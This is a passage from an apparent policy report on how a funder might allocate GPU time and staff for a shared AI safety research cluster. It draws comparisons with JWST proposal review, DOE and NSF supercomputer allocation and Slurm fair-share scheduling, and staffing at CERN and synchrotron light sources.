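| 6 | October 2026 | 3,639 | 138,460 | 18 |

The table uses the totals STScI first announced. They come from its *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2024) for Cycle 4, *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* (2025) for Cycle 5, and *JWST Observer News* for Cycle 6.

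The figures don't clearly show that language models caused the growth in proposals, though they make proposals much quicker to write. The number of proposals grew by 23% to 24% in each of Cycles 4, 5 and 6. It had grown faster in the telescope's first years, by about 28% per cycle, from 1,173 in Cycle 1 (according to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*) to 1,931 in Cycle 3. The average amount of telescope time requested has also increased, which faster writing wouldn't obviously cause. Still, growth might have slowed by now without AI.

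ALMA allows applicants to use AI, yet the number of proposals it received fell slightly, from about 1,700 in 2022 to 1,600 in 2025. The number may not have grown partly because each additional proposal obliges its team to review ten others. If so, that duty discourages applications as well as providing reviewers. ALMA is also an older telescope whose users know what it can do, so the comparison with Webb is loose.

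There is little direct evidence of how many applicants for telescope time use AI. Webb applicants must declare their use of it, and in Cycle 5 STScI issued five warnings over it and disqualified no proposals. Those figures are probably a poor guide to how many applicants used AI. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by a journal editor, discusses an estimate that over half of recent astronomy papers had help from a language model and that very few disclosed it. The estimate covers papers, not proposals, and depends on a guess at how often certain words would have appeared without language models.

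Journals have had a worse experience. Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review* that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT appeared, and that heavier AI use was associated with more rejections. Such submissions gain their writers little but still take up reviewers' time.

Some funders have responded by automating the initial screening. In a call funded by UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, an AI system rejected half of the applications from cybersecurity researchers before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). RoRI (2026), a report on peer review based partly on 39 interviews, argues that funders should stop trying to judge thousands of separate projects. STScI still relies on human reviewers and tells Webb's not to use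 generative AI to write their comments because that would breach confidentiality.

### Dividing computing among safety researchers

Webb's calendar would be far too slow for AI safety research. Astronomers who applied for Cycle 6 by the autumn of 2026 will get their data between July 2027 and June 2028, according to STScI's *JWST Call for Proposals for Cycle 6* (2026). A distant galaxy will look the same by then, but developers may have replaced the model a safety team wanted to study.

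Quarterly rounds with a decision within a month seem a better compromise than monthly rounds, which would be faster but may leave too few proposals to compare. A field that produces 60 good proposals a year would supply only five a month, and reviewers would learn little from ranking them. The funder could also copy the target-of-opportunity system by approving a team in advance to run a fixed set of tests on the next major model, then giving the team its GPU-hours on the day the model is released. Once a team has an allocation, software can schedule the individual jobs.

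Conflicts of interest will be harder to handle than delay. In a small field, most people qualified to judge a proposal have worked with the applicants, compete with them or hope to be hired by them, and anonymity won't hide a group that is known for one method. STScI can choose Webb reviewers from thousands of astronomers, yet it accepted seven of the 28 proposals (25%) that panel members submitted to panels they sat on, and only 18 of the 215 (8%) that they submitted to other panels. If each proposal had a 9% chance of success, seven or more of the 28 would succeed about once in a hundred times. The sample is too small to prove favouritism, and panel members may write their best proposals in their own speciality, but a safety funder should publish the same comparison.

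The problem takes another form when applicants review each other's proposals. At ALMA, a dishonest reviewer can mark down only ten of some 1,600 competitors, which hardly helps her own chances. If 30 safety teams applied and each reviewed ten proposals, a team could mark down about a third of its competitors. The funder can remove most of this temptation by dividing the applicants into two groups, giving each group half of the computing, and having each review only the other's proposals, so that no one judges a direct competitor. Friends could still help each other, so the funder would want a few outside reviewers, perhaps from computer security or statistics, even if they know less about the subject.

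Safety researchers also use language models more than most people do, so a funder should expect proposals that take almost no effort to write. Anonymous review makes this problem worse, because reviewers can't check a team's record to see whether it could carry out a well-written plan. The funder could have reviewers rank the anonymous plans, then have its staff check the teams behind the best ones. It could also limit each team to one open proposal and require each team to review other teams' proposals.

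Computing has an advantage over a telescope because a funder can award it in very small amounts. A trial of 500 GPU-hours on the fourteen-rack cluster would cost about $1,800, much less than the $6,400 of researchers' time that a Webb-style proposal takes. The funder could give a trial to any team with a sensible one-page plan and ask for results before awarding 50,000 hours. A team could still use AI to write an impressive account of its trial, but the funder could check that account against its own machines' records of what ran.

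## How supercomputing centres divide machine time

Supercomputing centres are the closest precedent for a shared safety cluster, because most of the largest supercomputers now use GPUs. Reviewers first award each project a number of hours, and a program called a scheduler then sets the order in which the projects' work runs. Centres routinely give newcomers a small trial award before a large one.

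### The American programmes

In the early 1980s most of the fastest American computers were in weapons laboratories and other government sites, and few university scientists could use them. A panel led by the mathematician Peter Lax drew attention to this in 1982, and the NSF set up five national centres in 1985 and 1986. XSEDE, a later programme that allocated time on NSF-funded machines, traces its practice of awarding time by merit review to those centres. ACCESS, the current programme, replaced XSEDE in 2022.

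DOE has bigger machines, including Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. It measures time on them in node-hours, where a node is one server. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, each with four AMD accelerators that programmers can treat as eight GPUs, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*, a guide from the centre that runs it. Three programmes divide the time on these machines:

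| Programme | Share of time | Usual award, in node-hours | What applicants write | Wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | 500,000 to 2 million | A full proposal with evidence that the code runs well | About five months |
| ALCC | 10% to 30% | About 680,000 on average in 2025 | Up to 15 pages, plus attachments | Four months |
| Director's discretion | About 10% | 15,000 to 20,000 on Frontier | An application at any time of year | Reviewed as it arrives |

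INCITE is for projects that need a large part of the machine. Panels of scientists judge the research, while the centres' staff check whether the team's software can use the computer efficiently. Unlike the Webb telescope's reviewers, INCITE's panels also assess the team's qualifications. For 2026, the programme awarded time to 75 of 143 proposals (INCITE, 2025). Two years earlier it had also chosen 75, but from 108 proposals, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. The success rate therefore fell from 69% to 52%.

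That is still far above Webb's 9%. Applicants for 2026 asked INCITE for 141 million node-hours, roughly twice the estimated supply. DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* offers ALCC projects about 36 million node-hours on Frontier and Aurora in 2026–27. If that is 30% of the total, the share that Budiardja gives for ALCC in *Allocation Programs at OLCF*, INCITE has about 72 million to award. Any astronomer with a good idea can propose an observation, whereas a team without suitable software has little reason to apply to INCITE, so the comparison with Webb doesn't show that scientists want supercomputers less than telescopes.

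ALCC favours research that DOE considers important, and responds to national emergencies. In 2020 it supplied 2.3 million node-hours for 21 COVID-19 projects (OLCF, 2021). It gives no money, and applicants must have secured funding for the research elsewhere (DOE Office of Science, *ALCC FAQ*). This rule prevents a centre from awarding hours to a team that can't pay anyone to use them. A safety funder could avoid the same mistake by deciding on salaries and GPU-hours together.

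Director's discretion time is mainly for preparation, in which a team can adapt its software, measure how fast it runs, and use the results in an INCITE proposal. Even these small awards are large by the standards of safety research. If each node counts as eight GPUs, 20,000 node-hours on Frontier are 160,000 GPU-hours, though on older and slower chips than a B300.

At Oak Ridge, an approved project cannot start until its leader passes a personnel check, which may take 15 days or more, and each institution signs a user agreement. Foreign collaborators wait 15 to 35 days for their own checks. Safety researchers often work with people in other countries, and these steps could take longer than the experiment.

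The large programmes have long application processes, but the awards justify them. An award of a million node-hours on Frontier provides four million accelerator-hours, which would be worth $4 million at $1 each. Suppose a proposal takes 200 hours to write, at $100 an hour. With 1.9 proposals for every award, the writing costs $38,000 per award, or about 1% of the award's value.

### Shorter forms for smaller awards

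ACCESS adjusts the paperwork to the amount requested. ACCESS's *Project Types* sets out four levels:

| Level | Limit in credits | Proposal | Review | When to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | An overview | Staff check eligibility and fit | Any time |
| Discover | 1.5 million | 1 page | Staff check eligibility and fit | Any time |
| Accelerate | 3 million | Up to 3 pages | A panel judges merit | Any time |
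| Maximize | No credit limit; awards are in machine time | Up to 10 pages | A panel judges merit | Every six months |

A credit is worth roughly one hour on one core of an ordinary processor. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* explains that GPU-hours require more credits, at rates that depend on the machine. If a machine's rate were 100 credits per GPU-hour, an Explore project would get up to 4,000 GPU-hours for a short description. Researchers don't have to choose a machine when they apply. ACCESS releases only half of the credits at the start.

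Applicants for ACCESS's Maximize allocations waited about two months in early 2025, from the 31 January deadline until awards started on 1 April. In the previous round, ACCESS awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours to 90 projects, and the average project received 90% of what it requested. *Announcements* (2025) also says that ACCESS machines had room for more good proposals.

This was before the GPU shortage of 2026, and spare time on a machine doesn't help researchers whose models don't fit on it. Still, a funder should ask any American university group that says it is short of computing whether it has applied to ACCESS. If the group was turned down or found the machines unsuitable, the funder will learn what to buy. If the group had never heard of ACCESS, paying someone to help safety researchers with applications might be a better use of money than buying GPUs.

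### How the scheduler orders jobs

A project with an allocation still has to queue. Its members submit jobs, each a program with a request for a number of nodes and a maximum running time. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, calculates a priority for each waiting job by adding up several weighted factors, which SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* lists. They include how long the job has waited, how large it is, and its "fair share", which compares a group's recent use with its entitlement. The classic formula is

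F = 2^(−U/S)

where U is the group's share of recent use and S is the share to which it is entitled. A group that has used nothing has an F of 1, and a group that has used exactly its share has an F of 0.5. If a group is entitled to 10% of the machine and has used 20%, U/S is 2 and F is 0.25. Its jobs will usually start after those of groups that have used less of their shares.

The centre discounts older use by choosing a half-life, so use from one half-life ago counts half as much as use today. An example in *Slurm job scheduler*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark, sets the half-life at seven days. With that setting, if the group above stopped running jobs while everyone else kept the machine equally busy, its U would fall from 20% to 10% in a week, and its F would rise to 0.5.

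The weights matter as much as the formula. The Danish example gives fair share ten times the weight of waiting time. If a centre used those weights with the classic formula, a job with an F of 0.5 would get 250,000 more points than one with an F of 0.25, while waiting could add at most 100,000. A group that had used twice its share might then wait for as long as lighter users kept submitting jobs. This protects small groups but could stall a project whose work comes in bursts.

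The formula can also penalise people for what their colleagues do. In an example from SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm*, two people share an account and are each entitled to 5% of the machine. One has used 25% of it and the other nothing, yet the second person's F is only 0.125 because part of her colleague's use counts against her. Slurm's default changed in 2019 to Fair Tree, which ranks accounts first and then the people within them. Under Fair Tree, she would rank ahead of her colleague but still behind everyone in an account that had used less of its share.

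Fair-share scheduling determines the order in which jobs run but doesn't limit how much machine time a group can use. A group that finds the machine empty at a weekend can use all of it. This works well for a university department, which mainly needs to manage a queue. National centres also have to deliver the hours they promised to each project, so they track the hours each project has left and give lower priority to those that have used theirs up.

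### Making room for large jobs

If a scheduler started every job as soon as it fitted, small jobs would take each node as it became free, and a job needing thousands of nodes might never start. The largest American centres therefore strongly favour large jobs. Oak Ridge says it treated the largest jobs on Summit, Frontier's predecessor, as though they had already waited 15 days, to meet DOE's quota for jobs that need at least a fifth of the machine. Those jobs could run for up to 24 hours, while jobs on 45 nodes or fewer were limited to two hours. Argonne raises the priority of large jobs on Aurora at the start of most weeks, on what it calls Big Run Day.

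Other centres have the opposite policy. CRCD, at the University of Pittsburgh, favours short jobs and, on most of its clusters, small ones, according to its *Job scheduling policy*. Neither approach is more efficient in general. Oak Ridge would waste its machine if it ran work that a university cluster could handle, whereas Pittsburgh serves many people who each need a few processors.

Clearing a machine for one large job is expensive. Suppose the fourteen-rack cluster from the earlier cost estimate is running only 24-hour jobs, with their starting times spread evenly. If the scheduler stops admitting new jobs, the last one finishes a day later, and the GPUs sit idle for an average of 12 hours. With 1,008 GPUs at $2.92 an hour each, this wastes about $35,000. With two-hour jobs, the loss would be about $3,000. Time limits therefore help researchers with large jobs as well as those waiting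 to run small ones, although anyone running a longer experiment then has to save its progress and rejoin the queue.

Schedulers recover much of the lost time by backfilling. They reserve a starting time for the large job and meanwhile run smaller jobs that will finish before then. If some GPUs will be idle for five hours, a four-hour job can use them without delaying anyone. Backfilling depends on users' estimates of how long their jobs will take, and users have a reason to overestimate because the scheduler stops jobs that exceed the time requested. Argonne encourages accurate estimates by letting shorter jobs gain priority faster, according to ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*.

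A centre can also limit how much future machine time a person's running jobs can take up. BYU, a university in Utah, describes a limit on the number of processors in use multiplied by the time their jobs have left. Under a limit of 1,000 GPU-hours, someone could start a one-hour job on 1,000 GPUs or a 100-hour job on ten. As those jobs near completion, that person can start more. A safety cluster could use this rule to let researchers try an idea briefly on many GPUs without letting anyone occupy the machine for a week.

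### Taking back unused hours

Unused machine time is lost, so allocations expire, usually after a year. Researchers are poor at predicting how quickly they will use theirs. *Allocation Reductions*, from NERSC, DOE's computing centre in Berkeley, reports that by 1 October 2024 only 39.7% of projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their initial GPU award by the end of the year, while 23.9% had already used that much. If NERSC had waited until December to reduce the slow projects' allocations, those projects would have tried to use their hours at once, and most of the fast ones would have had little or nothing left.

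NERSC takes back some machine time from projects that fall behind during the first three quarters, and DOE's programme managers give it to other projects. ALCC does something similar on fixed dates (1 November and 1 March for the current year). Argonne lets INCITE and ALCC projects continue after their hours run out. In the first eleven months, these projects can keep running large jobs at normal priority until they have used 125% of their allocation, and their other jobs run only when there are spare nodes.

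When unused hours expire, a group may run experiments of little value just to use them up, which raises utilisation without helping the research. Cutting unused hours in small, frequent steps reduces this temptation because a group loses fewer hours each time. It would also help if groups could return hours they don't need without harming their chances in the next round.

### Why a full machine is slow to use

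High utilisation lowers the cost of each used hour, but it lengthens the queue. Imagine a machine that runs one job at a time, with jobs arriving at random and varying randomly in length. If ρ is the fraction of time the machine is busy, the average job waits

ρ / (1 − ρ)

average job lengths before it starts. At 50% utilisation the wait is one job length, at 80% it is 4, and at 95% it is 19. A nearly full machine has little spare time in which to clear a backlog, so each unlucky bunch of arrivals delays many jobs behind it.

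Waits are much shorter on large clusters because they run many jobs at once, and one is usually about to finish. If every job needs one rack of the fourteen-rack cluster, the standard extension of the formula to several machines gives an average wait of about 0.12 job lengths at 80% utilisation and 1.1 at 95%. For a 24-hour job, that is about three hours at 80% and 27 hours at 95%.

| Utilisation | Wait with one machine, in job lengths | Wait for one rack of fourteen, in job lengths | Cost per used GPU-hour |
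|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.12 | $3.65 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.1 | $3.07 |

On the cluster, raising utilisation from 80% to 95% would cut the cost by 16% and make the average wait more than nine times as long. That is probably a bad trade for a safety researcher who looks at each test result before deciding what to run next, but it would be a good one for someone who has 5,000 evaluation runs ready and doesn't mind when they finish.

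These figures make the cluster look better than it would be in practice. A job that needs every rack gains nothing from the racks being separate and has to wait until all of them are free. Researchers also don't submit jobs at random times, because many of them share the same conference deadlines. A yearly average of 80% may include months at 60% and weeks when demand far exceeds capacity.

### Public computing for AI

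Governments have begun to apply these arrangements to AI research. The NSF says it began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The pilot gives researchers and teachers access to computers, datasets and models from public bodies and companies. Its first projects included work on the safety and security of language models, Executive Gov (2024) reports.

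NAIRR reviews requests monthly and makes one-year awards. In 2024 demand slowed reviews, and the NAIRR pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* warned applicants that a decision could take three months. More recently, reviews have generally taken less than a month, according to *Allocations*, a guide from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. That is fast enough for most safety projects and much faster than INCITE.

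Small awards can produce publishable research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes how Cornell researchers used a start-up allocation to build a simulated environment for testing whether AI models can tie and untie knots. The models managed simple untying but did worse as the knots became more complex. The team presented the results at NeurIPS.

NAIRR is now moving from a pilot to a permanent service. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post from a company that sells grant-writing software, reports that the NSF has awarded $35 million for an operations centre. It says the pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators in roughly two and a half years, without dedicated operations staff or a support desk. That number is small compared with all the scientists the NSF funds, but probably large compared with the number of academic groups working on AI safety. A private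 funder that paid for general academic access to GPUs would partly duplicate NAIRR. It could do more by paying for what NAIRR can't easily provide, such as a secure place to study a company's unreleased model.

Britain's AI Research Resource began with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI, which fully opened in 2025, has more than 5,000 GPUs, about five times as many as Dawn. The government promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the resource. This gives the institute computing time when it needs it, but other safety researchers have to compete with everyone else.

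The European Union and its member states set up EuroHPC to buy supercomputers. In 2025 it opened calls for AI proposals, aimed mainly at start-ups and other companies. It offers three sizes of award and aims to decide on small requests within days and on the largest within about two weeks. EuroHPC can decide this quickly partly because it requires little scientific review for small awards.

UK Research and Innovation is also spending £76 million ($102 million) on four national computing resources for general science, at Birmingham, Cambridge, Edinburgh and University College London (UCL). According to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*, the money covers the equipment and five years of expert service, up to 2031. Paying for both together protects the centres from the pressure on running costs that DOE's laboratories face each year. At the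 prices used earlier, $102 million would buy about eleven GB300 racks and run them for five years with ten engineers. The British resources will provide less AI computing than that, because part of the money is for ordinary processors, including more than 37,000 cores at UCL. They are meant to suit different kinds of research and to attract people who have never used a supercomputer.

### Rules for a safety cluster

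Safety researchers run many short experiments, rush before deadlines, and occasionally need a large training run. A single queue would serve these needs badly, so it makes sense to treat them separately.

The funder could reserve two of the fourteen racks for jobs of under two hours and run those racks at about 50% utilisation instead of 80%. The extra idle time would cost about $1.1 million a year. If the cluster served 100 researchers who each cost $300,000 a year, the reserve would pay for itself by saving them about 4% of their time, or an hour and a half a week. Interruptible jobs could use some of the idle GPUs. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) has a queue for such jobs, which guarantees them one hour before they may be interrupted and charges 80% of the normal rate, according to TACC's *Running Jobs*. Large sets of evaluations would suit this kind of queue, since each run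 is separate and losing one does little harm.

Deadline rushes are harder to manage. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Kestrel Job Priorities* describes a rule that lets researchers with a deadline use up their allocation at twice the normal rate in return for a small increase in priority. This works when one group is in a hurry, but if every group is preparing papers for the same conference, they will all use double the allocation and keep the same places in the queue.

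Spare capacity does more to shorten a rush. Suppose that for two weeks before a conference, researchers ask for one and a half times what the cluster can supply. By the deadline the backlog is seven days' work, and the last jobs submitted will miss it. The cluster then clears the backlog in five weeks if demand falls to 80% of capacity, but takes twenty weeks if demand falls only to 95%. Renting enough GPUs on demand to avoid the backlog would take about 170,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.6 million at late-2026 prices, if any were available. The funder would do better to ask groups without a deadline to pause, perhaps by giving them extra hours the following month.

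A large run needs a scheduled date more than it needs high priority in the queue. Training the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, at 233,000 GPU-hours, would occupy twelve racks for about eleven days, so other users should be told in advance. The funder could schedule one or two such periods each quarter, away from the main conference deadlines, and require the team to show first that its code runs reliably on one rack. In other weeks, Oak Ridge's preference for large jobs would do more harm than good, because most safety experiments don't become more valuable by using more GPUs at once.

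For everything else, fair share with a half-life of a few weeks is probably better than fixed yearly allocations, since few safety groups can predict a year's work. A long half-life would leave a group with low priority for months after a productive burst, and a very short one would let heavy users return to the front of the queue within days. Fair share also works for automated research agents, which can submit jobs all night, because priority is based on the GPU-hours a group uses, not the number of jobs. If an agent used too many, the group's own researchers would have to wait longer, which gives them a reason to supervise it.

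The scheduler's records would also help the funder decide whether to expand. If jobs that need a few GPUs start within minutes for most of the year, new racks would mostly sit idle. Long waits outside the deadline season would be better evidence of a shortage, provided reviewers would have approved the queued experiments.

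## How many staff and researchers a facility needs

A funder that adds computing hardware also has to decide how many people to pay. Other fields have many staffing ratios, but a single ratio often combines three groups. The first keeps the equipment running, whether or not anyone is using it. The second helps outside researchers use it, for example by setting up a beamline or speeding up slow code. The third is the researchers themselves, who mostly work elsewhere and are paid by their universities or grants.

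### What the ratios count

CERN had 2,575 staff and 12,639 users at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). The staff figure is in full-time equivalents and leaves out 1,235 fellows and graduates, whom CERN employs early in their careers. CERN therefore has one staff member for about every five users, or one for every 3.3 if fellows and graduates are included. Many of the staff have little to do with users, since CERN also has its own theorists, safety officers and public exhibitions.

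Only 294 of CERN's staff work on the LHC machine itself, or one for every 43 users. In 2025 CERN spent 125 million Swiss francs on the machine, 47% of it on staff. This budget does not cover the detectors or the smaller accelerators that feed the LHC. That year, radiation made the LHC's controls fail near one detector, so CERN added shielding. A damaged vacuum part also limited the strength of one beam for half the year.

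Figures for light sources vary just as much. *Beta Test of Alternative Metrics for Assessing the BES Light Sources* (Dehmer, 2005) reported that four American sources had 403 staff for 179 working beamlines, or 2.3 per beamline. The count included the people who helped users directly and a share of the electricians, vacuum specialists, computing staff and safety officers, but apparently not the crews who ran the rings.

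By contrast, the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble had 618 staff for 41 beamlines in 2010, according to *Introducing 'facilitymetrics'* (Hallonsten, 2013). That is 15 per beamline, nearly seven times the American figure, mainly because it counts everyone the facility employed. But it still understates the staff needed per beamline, because outside groups ran ten of the beamlines with their own people. Dividing the ESRF's staff by the other 31 gives 20 each. A staff chart from the Advanced Light Source (2025), a ring in Berkeley, lists some of the specialists a narrow count can miss, including radiation physicists and engineers who maintain the accelerator's safety systems.

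STScI has 850 staff, according to its *2025 in Review*. As well as working on Hubble and Webb, they were preparing for a third telescope, Roman, and looking after data from 25 missions, so the average for Hubble and Webb was below 425 staff each.

| Institution | Staff counted | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, 2025 | All 2,575 | 12,639 users | 1 to 4.9 |
| CERN, 2025 | 294 on the LHC machine | 12,639 users | 1 to 43 |
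| ESRF, 2010 | All 618 | 6,318 users | 1 to 10 |
| ESRF, 2010 | All 618 | 41 beamlines | 15 per beamline |
| Four US light sources, 2004 | 403 in beamline support | About 8,000 users | 1 to 20 |
| Four US light sources, 2004 | 403 in beamline support | 179 beamlines | 2.3 per beamline |
| STScI, 2025 | All 850 | Two working telescopes | 425 per telescope |

Supercomputing centres need the same kinds of staff, but staff-to-user ratios would be especially misleading for them because DOE's centres count everyone with an active account as a user. The NAIRR pilot served about 900 teams and educators without any dedicated operations staff because it gave them access to machines that other organisations were already running with their own employees.

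### How particle physics divides its money

Comparing spending on machines with spending on research avoids some of these problems. *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (Rameika, 2026) gives the fiscal 2026 budget of DOE's particle physics office as $430.6 million for research, $392.1 million for running facilities and $412.4 million for building projects. The office therefore spends $1.87 on machines for each dollar of research. It supports 1,003 scientists with doctorates and 448 graduate students. The research money comes to $297,000 per person, close to the $300,000 assumed earlier for a safety researcher.

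But the division between research and machines depends partly on how spending is classified. Project money pays physicists and engineers as well as contractors. Someone who spends three years building a detector and then analyses its data may move from the project budget to the research budget without changing jobs. If $100 million of the project money paid for people like this, counting it as research would lower the ratio from 1.87 to 1.33.

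Other costs may also be counted in unexpected places. The operations budget includes the American computers that physicists use to analyse LHC data, so some of their computing support counts as spending on machines. The research budget pays for developing new detectors and accelerators, and only about 30% of it goes to universities. Many American physicists depend on the LHC, but the office does not pay to run it because CERN does that. Including a share of the LHC's running costs would raise the ratio.

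Nuclear physics has a separate budget from the same department and spends a larger share of it on machines. The nuclear physics office has $866 million, of which 23% goes to research, 57% to operations and 20% to construction, or $3.35 on machines for every dollar on research. Rameika reports that the office supports more than 1,400 staff with doctorates and 720 graduate students. The research money comes to $94,000 for each of them, too little to cover salaries and overheads at American laboratories, so the office probably pays many of these scientists from its operations budget.

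A safety funder could end up with very different numbers of researchers depending on which ratio it copies. It should at least decide in advance which budget pays for an engineer who splits the week evenly between maintaining GPUs and improving researchers' experiments.

### What happens when support is thin

In 2005, the American light sources had reliable accelerators, which delivered over 95% of their scheduled hours, but too few people to make full use of them. About 100 places for beamlines had either obsolete instruments or none, and only 15% of the working beamlines were in the best technical condition. The facilities estimated that they needed another 295 support staff, so they had 58% of the number they considered ideal.

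All four facilities would have gained from a high staffing estimate, and the team that checked the estimates for consistency had one senior member from each. Dehmer acknowledged that many of the empty places could never have held a first-rate beamline, so hiring alone would not have filled them.

A facility can also save on staff by relying on outside teams. The Advanced Photon Source, a DOE light source near Chicago, opened in the 1990s without enough money for a full set of beamlines. Outside teams built and maintained most of them and helped visiting users. Hallonsten reports that the teams coordinated badly and that maintenance and user support suffered until the facility reorganised and got a larger budget. The ESRF had money from the start for 30 complete beamlines and the staff to run them. Its founding documents also reserved a fifth of its operating budget for new and refurbished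 instruments.

In 2010 the ESRF had 25% more staff than the Advanced Photon Source and 69% more users. That fits the idea that good support lets a facility serve more people, but the comparison is rough because the Advanced Photon Source's staff figure leaves out people employed by outside teams.

Outside teams want something in return for their work, and at the ESRF they keep two thirds of the time on the beamlines they run. Even without such a rule, a GPU cluster with no support staff would favour well-staffed groups, because a group with its own engineers could start work at once while a lone academic struggled to get her code running. A funder that wants to bring new people into safety research would then be helping the groups that need help least.

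Budget cuts can reduce the staff support for a telescope even if its observing time stays the same. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) warned in June 2025 that it might have to cut Webb's science operations by 25% to 35%, according to Astronomy's *James Webb, Hubble space telescopes face reduction in operations over funding shortfalls* (2025). NASA had set the operating budget too low in 2011, inflation had reduced its value, and the government was proposing to cut it from $187 million to $140 million. Webb has 17 observing modes, and each needs people to calibrate it and keep it working. Neill Reid of STScI expected staff losses to mean fewer modes, less help for users and less efficient scheduling.

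For Hubble, STScI planned to stop updating the calibration of some instruments. Astronomers could still use them, but would have to work out how the detectors' sensitivity had changed, which is harder for a newcomer than for a team that has used the instrument for years. The warning about Webb concerned a proposed budget, and STScI still offered about 8,000 hours in the competition it opened that August. The number of hours offered would be a poor measure of the damage, because an astronomer can receive all the observing time she was awarded and still be unable to interpret her data.

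Poor support on a GPU cluster is most expensive during long runs. At $3.65 per GPU-hour, the 70-billion-parameter training run described earlier would cost about $850,000 and take eleven days. If the software loaded the training text incorrectly, utilisation would still look excellent, and if nobody noticed for three days, the mistake would waste about $230,000, or three quarters of the yearly cost of an engineer.

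### Engineers who write research software

The person most likely to catch that mistake is a research software engineer, who writes and maintains the programs researchers depend on. British researchers coined the title in 2012 because universities employed many people to do this work but had no recognised career for them. These engineers typically held research posts tied to a single grant. Their employers judged them on published papers, although keeping a program working for other people rarely produces one.

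Safety researchers can usually program, because their experiments are written in code. But making an experiment run reliably on a thousand GPUs takes different skills from writing one that works once on two.

Some universities have responded to the career problem by forming central groups of engineers, whom research projects hire for a few months at a time. The engineers can keep their jobs when a project ends and bring what they learned to the next one. But the group has to find enough paying projects, and an engineer who joins a project may need weeks to understand the research. A shared safety facility could offer the same kind of job. A small nonprofit would find this harder, because it might have only enough work for a half-time engineer and no one to cover for her when she is away.

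FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety research organisation in Berkeley, gives some idea of when a group starts to need a dedicated infrastructure engineer. It advertised for its first, at $100,000 to $175,000 a year, when it expected to double its research team within 12 to 18 months. The engineer would look after a cluster of rented H100s, adapt it to experiments that span several servers, track how much computing each experiment used, and improve security. FAR.AI also asked for someone willing to be on call before major deadlines.

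Until then, FAR.AI had managed its cluster without a specialist. Engineers with other duties had built it and would stay to advise the new recruit, and the cloud provider's staff replaced broken parts, so "one engineer" understates the labour involved. Still, the post suggests that a research group can rent a fair amount of computing before it needs a full-time engineer. The organisation planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 during 2026, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If the advertisement refers to growth of about that size, it implies one dedicated engineer for every 15 to 30 researchers.

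### Staffing the fourteen-rack cluster

The fourteen-rack cluster costs about $26 million a year, including ten engineers. The precedents give very different answers about how many people should go with it, even if each researcher or engineer costs the same $300,000:

| Precedent | Calculation | Researchers or users | Facility staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| US particle physics, 2026 | $1 of research per $1.87 of machines | 46 researchers | Not given |
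| US nuclear physics, 2026 | $1 of research per $3.35 of machines | 26 researchers | Not given |
| ESRF, 2010 | Same users and staff per unit of budget | About 1,700 users | About 160 |
| LHC machine, 2025 | Same spending on staff relative to other running costs | Not given | 13 |

The ESRF row treats a 2010 euro as a 2026 dollar, but no reasonable adjustment would bring it close to the other rows. Its user count is as high as 1,700 because most people who use a light source visit for only a few days a year. The ESRF also spends much of its budget on people, whereas about 70% of the cluster's yearly cost is the declining value of its hardware. Copying the ESRF's staffing would therefore give the cluster a payroll of $48 million, nearly twice its whole budget.

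The two physics budgets are more useful for deciding how many researchers to fund, because they include the cost of building machines and cover people who do research all year. With 46 researchers, each would have an average of 22 GPUs and about 154,000 used GPU-hours a year. With 26, each would have 39 GPUs. These amounts are generous, since four GPUs can fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model. Even with 100 researchers, a funder could give each one ten GPUs, so a funder that follows the physics precedents may buy too much hardware for the people it has.

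The LHC is a surprisingly good guide to how many staff are needed to run the equipment. CERN spends 87 centimes on the machine's staff for every franc of other running costs. Space, power and cooling for the racks cost about $4.5 million a year, so the same ratio would pay for 13 engineers, close to the ten already in the budget. The numbers are close partly by luck, because employees of the company hosting the racks do some of the work that CERN's staff do for the LHC.

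The number of staff needed to support users is much harder to estimate. At FAR.AI's implied rate, 46 researchers would need two or three engineers. If the researchers formed twelve teams, and each team had the 2.3 support staff that a beamline had in 2004, the cluster would need 27 people. At the staffing level the light sources considered ideal, it would need 47, or about one per researcher. These beamline-based figures are certainly too high for GPUs, because a beamline needs people nearby around the clock and its users may be seeing the instrument for the first time. FAR.AI's rate may be too low for a shared cluster, because its researchers all work for one organisation and can ask a colleague for help.

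A sensible start would be to hire the ten engineers and assign three or four of them to helping researchers. The facility could then record how long requests for help wait, how many runs fail because of avoidable mistakes, and whether new groups fail more often than experienced ones. If new groups do fail more often, another engineer is probably worth more than another rack. One engineer costs about as much as 82,000 used GPU-hours, just over 1% of what the cluster supplies in a year, so preventing that much waste would cover her cost.

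### Whether research agents change the ratios

All these calculations assume that people design and start the experiments. A researcher doing this by hand would struggle to use 154,000 GPU-hours a year on small experiments. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about twelve GPU-hours, so she would have to do it about 13,000 times a year. AI research agents could run that many experiments, which would let a small team make full use of a large cluster.

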